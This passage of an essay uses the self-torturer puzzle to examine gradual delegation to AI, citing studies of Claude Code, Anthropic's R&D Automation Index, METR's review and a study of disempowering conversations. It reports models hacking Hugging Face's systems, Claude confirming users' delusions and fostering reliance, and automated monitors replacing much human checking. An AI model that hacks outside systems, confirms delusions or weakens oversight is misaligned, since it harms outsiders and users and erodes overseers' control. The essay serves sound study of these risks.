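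People who knew more about their task got more out of each instruction. A novice's instruction led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. If someone needs to know a subject to direct an AI working on it, an owner who forgets pricing will also get worse at telling the system how to price. The evidence is indirect, because a model inferred both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. Someone who writes precise instructions may look expert and get good results for reasons other than knowledge.

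People are less involved in more complex tasks. In a sample of nearly a million individual actions by systems that other companies had built on Claude, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks showed signs of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because people can't approve every step of a very long task, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence.

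Only 0.8 percent of those actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure offers limited reassurance because the researchers had to judge each action by itself and couldn't see how the actions combined. A firm might easily undo any one of a thousand changes to its price list but be unable to restore the list as it stood a year earlier.

### A company that measures its own dial

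Anthropic also delegates its own research to Claude, and in September 2026 it began publishing how much. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

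In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development (level 4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of it (level 3). On a dial with a thousand settings, 26 percent would be setting 260. The self-torturer, who moves up one setting a week, would take five years to reach that setting, compared with about six months for Anthropic.

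IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement. If the 378 kinds counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. Steps of one kind of task each are smaller than the owner's ten handovers and larger than notches.

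The index can rise suddenly even if the work changes slowly. Staff might check a kind of task a little less each time for months, but it would count towards the 26 percent only once the rater put it at level 4. Or a new model may have moved dozens of kinds of task to level 4 at once. The two published figures, for February and August, can't show which happened.

When Claude is the rater, it is judging its own share of the work. It may overstate that share by taking a colleague's enthusiastic message at face value, or understate it by missing help that nobody wrote down. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a partial outside check. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance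 and not through fully autonomous contributions. That is consistent with the empty level 5 but doesn't confirm the 26 percent. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published review.

A person supervises each task that Claude leads, but people see only a small part of what happens. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were active at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and sends the 50 most urgent to people. Anthropic has thus delegated much of the checking too, and human checking is the part of delegation that can shrink in steps as small as the notches on the self-torturer's dial.

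Anthropic has gained a lot from delegating work to AI. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so even a company with this much data knows only roughly how much it has gained.

### Conversations that people rate highly

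People who ask an AI system about a marriage or a quarrel can't check the answer the way programmers can often check whether code works. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations held on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025.

A small model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales, and further models grouped and summarised them so the researchers didn't have to read private exchanges. Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that often confused moderate with severe could still meet it.

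The scales measure potential, meaning the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers usually couldn't see what the user did next. The last column of the table shows the number of conversations they grouped, divided by 1.5 million, so each figure is a minimum.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of the severe level | Severe | Moderate or severe |
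|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | At least 0.48% |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | At least 0.53% |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | At least 0.88% |

The levels on the scale for actions resemble successive steps in delegation. A moderate rating means that the user regularly delegates some significant decisions, and a severe rating means that the user delegates many, across different parts of life. The severe level is the closest these records come to full delegation. Moderate cases outnumber severe ones by at least ten to one, so few conversations come from people near that endpoint. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales, compared with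 less than 1 percent of those on software.

Within a single conversation, most people who delegated actions came back for instructions at one decision point after another, and the stakes stayed about the same. A substantial minority moved on to higher-stakes decisions. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so their findings don't settle whether people escalate over months.

To learn what users thought, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, the conversations they considered risky, those with moderate or severe potential, got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

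By contrast, conversations scored well below average when their text showed that harm had followed. In about one conversation in 5,500 in the December sample, a user had acted on the AI's advice in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. The low ratings partly follow from how the researchers identified these cases, since a user who has just written "it wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The two sets of ratings also come from different conversations, and nobody asked users to rate the same conversation again later, so the ratings can't show one person changing their mind.

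Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and rated those conversations above average. This is a serious difference from the self-torturer, who can always tell that setting 1000 is worse than 0. Someone persuaded by a conversation that his neighbours are spying on him can no longer make that comparison.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of topics can't explain the whole increase. The researchers could not tell whether people had come to trust Claude more, whether the models had changed, or whether different people were giving ratings.

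### When the device affects the wish to advance

An AI system's answers can strengthen a user's wish to delegate, whereas Quinn's device does nothing to make the man want the next notch more. In the most common pattern among conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it and sought confirmation again. Most of these conversations escalated. In the rarer cases of severe reliance, some users consulted Claude before almost every action and kept returning even though they had said they meant to act on their own. It is uncertain whether Claude's answers caused this. A person with a growing delusion might have escalated with any listener, or with none. A fair test would randomly give similar users either confirming or questioning answers and compare how many in each group came back.

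Companies train AI models partly on people's preferences, so if users reward answers that encourage them to defer, later models may also give more of them. The researchers tested for this effect with 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. For each prompt they collected 32 answers and picked the one that scored highest on a standard preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the rest, so this preference model neither favoured nor penalised such answers overall.

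An AI system can also lead people to delegate less. At the lowest level of the value scale, Claude helps users work out their own values. In Claude Code, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. The self-torturer puzzle includes no such prompt to reconsider.

### Whether people sense a loss

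Participants in controlled experiments often failed to notice what they had or hadn't learned, and surveys rarely test for this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is one that tried. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in successive rounds. The three groups were not the same, because some people left and others joined.

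In the first round, 11 of the 21 participants used AI every day, and in the third, 22 of the 23 did. That rise is too large to be due to chance alone, but it might partly reflect who agreed to take part. Participants in the third round were also less confident that they could prove an answer correct when a problem was difficult or complex. They may have sensed that their ability to check answers was falling behind their willingness to ask AI for them.

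Participants' accuracy fell from 95 percent on the simplest of four mathematical problems to 48 percent on the hardest. This doesn't show that AI had weakened their skills, because accuracy would be expected to fall on harder problems anyway and the study had no group without AI. On the hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their answer was right exceeded the share who were right by about 35 percentage points. These shares may not be directly comparable, since only people who used ChatGPT on a problem rated their answer, while the accuracy figure may include others. Hümmer and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that six months is too short to determine how skills develop in the long run or whether people reverse course.

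Anthropic has asked its staff about AI, but the answers that METR examined concern speed and risk more than skill. In informal polls in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

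If people can misjudge their speed this badly, their sense of how much skill they are losing is probably unreliable too, so the owner would learn more by testing her staff without the system than by asking them.

### Going back

People regularly take small amounts of work back from Claude. Of the interruptions in Claude Code, 7 percent came from users who had received enough help to go on alone, and another 7 percent from users who wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves. If experienced users' interruptions are for these reasons as often as other users' are, they take over in about one turn in eighty. Taking over is easy for them because they handed off the work only minutes earlier.

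Leaving auto mode is just as easy, but it restores less control than it seems to. The user gets the permission requests back, but people approve 97 percent of those. She is making the decisions again only if she reads what she approves. Likewise, the delivery firm's owner could go back to approving every price and still leave the pricing to the system.

A larger reversal followed a security breach. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI wrote in early September 2026 that it had paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was responding to harm that outsiders could see, not to a gradual loss of skill that staff had noticed. It lost training time by pausing, but the owner would have to both stop her system and set prices herself while it was off. OpenAI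 announced the pause in an update on its efforts to automate research, so it had not abandoned that aim.

In an essay on 12 September, while METR's review was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its work. The review found that Anthropic was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

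A company that fears the endpoint and keeps advancing looks much like the self-torturer, but its preferences need not be circular. Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic can consistently prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and a race to slowing down alone. It may keep going because of its competitors, as with the button that warms the earth.

Anthropic could still take back some of the work that Claude leads. People led nearly all of it in February, and six months is a short time to forget how, although the pilots who stopped flying for four months already remembered procedures less well. The amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than lost skill. Anthropic has 30,000 agents running at any time, so its staff could probably still do each kind of task, but not nearly as much of it.
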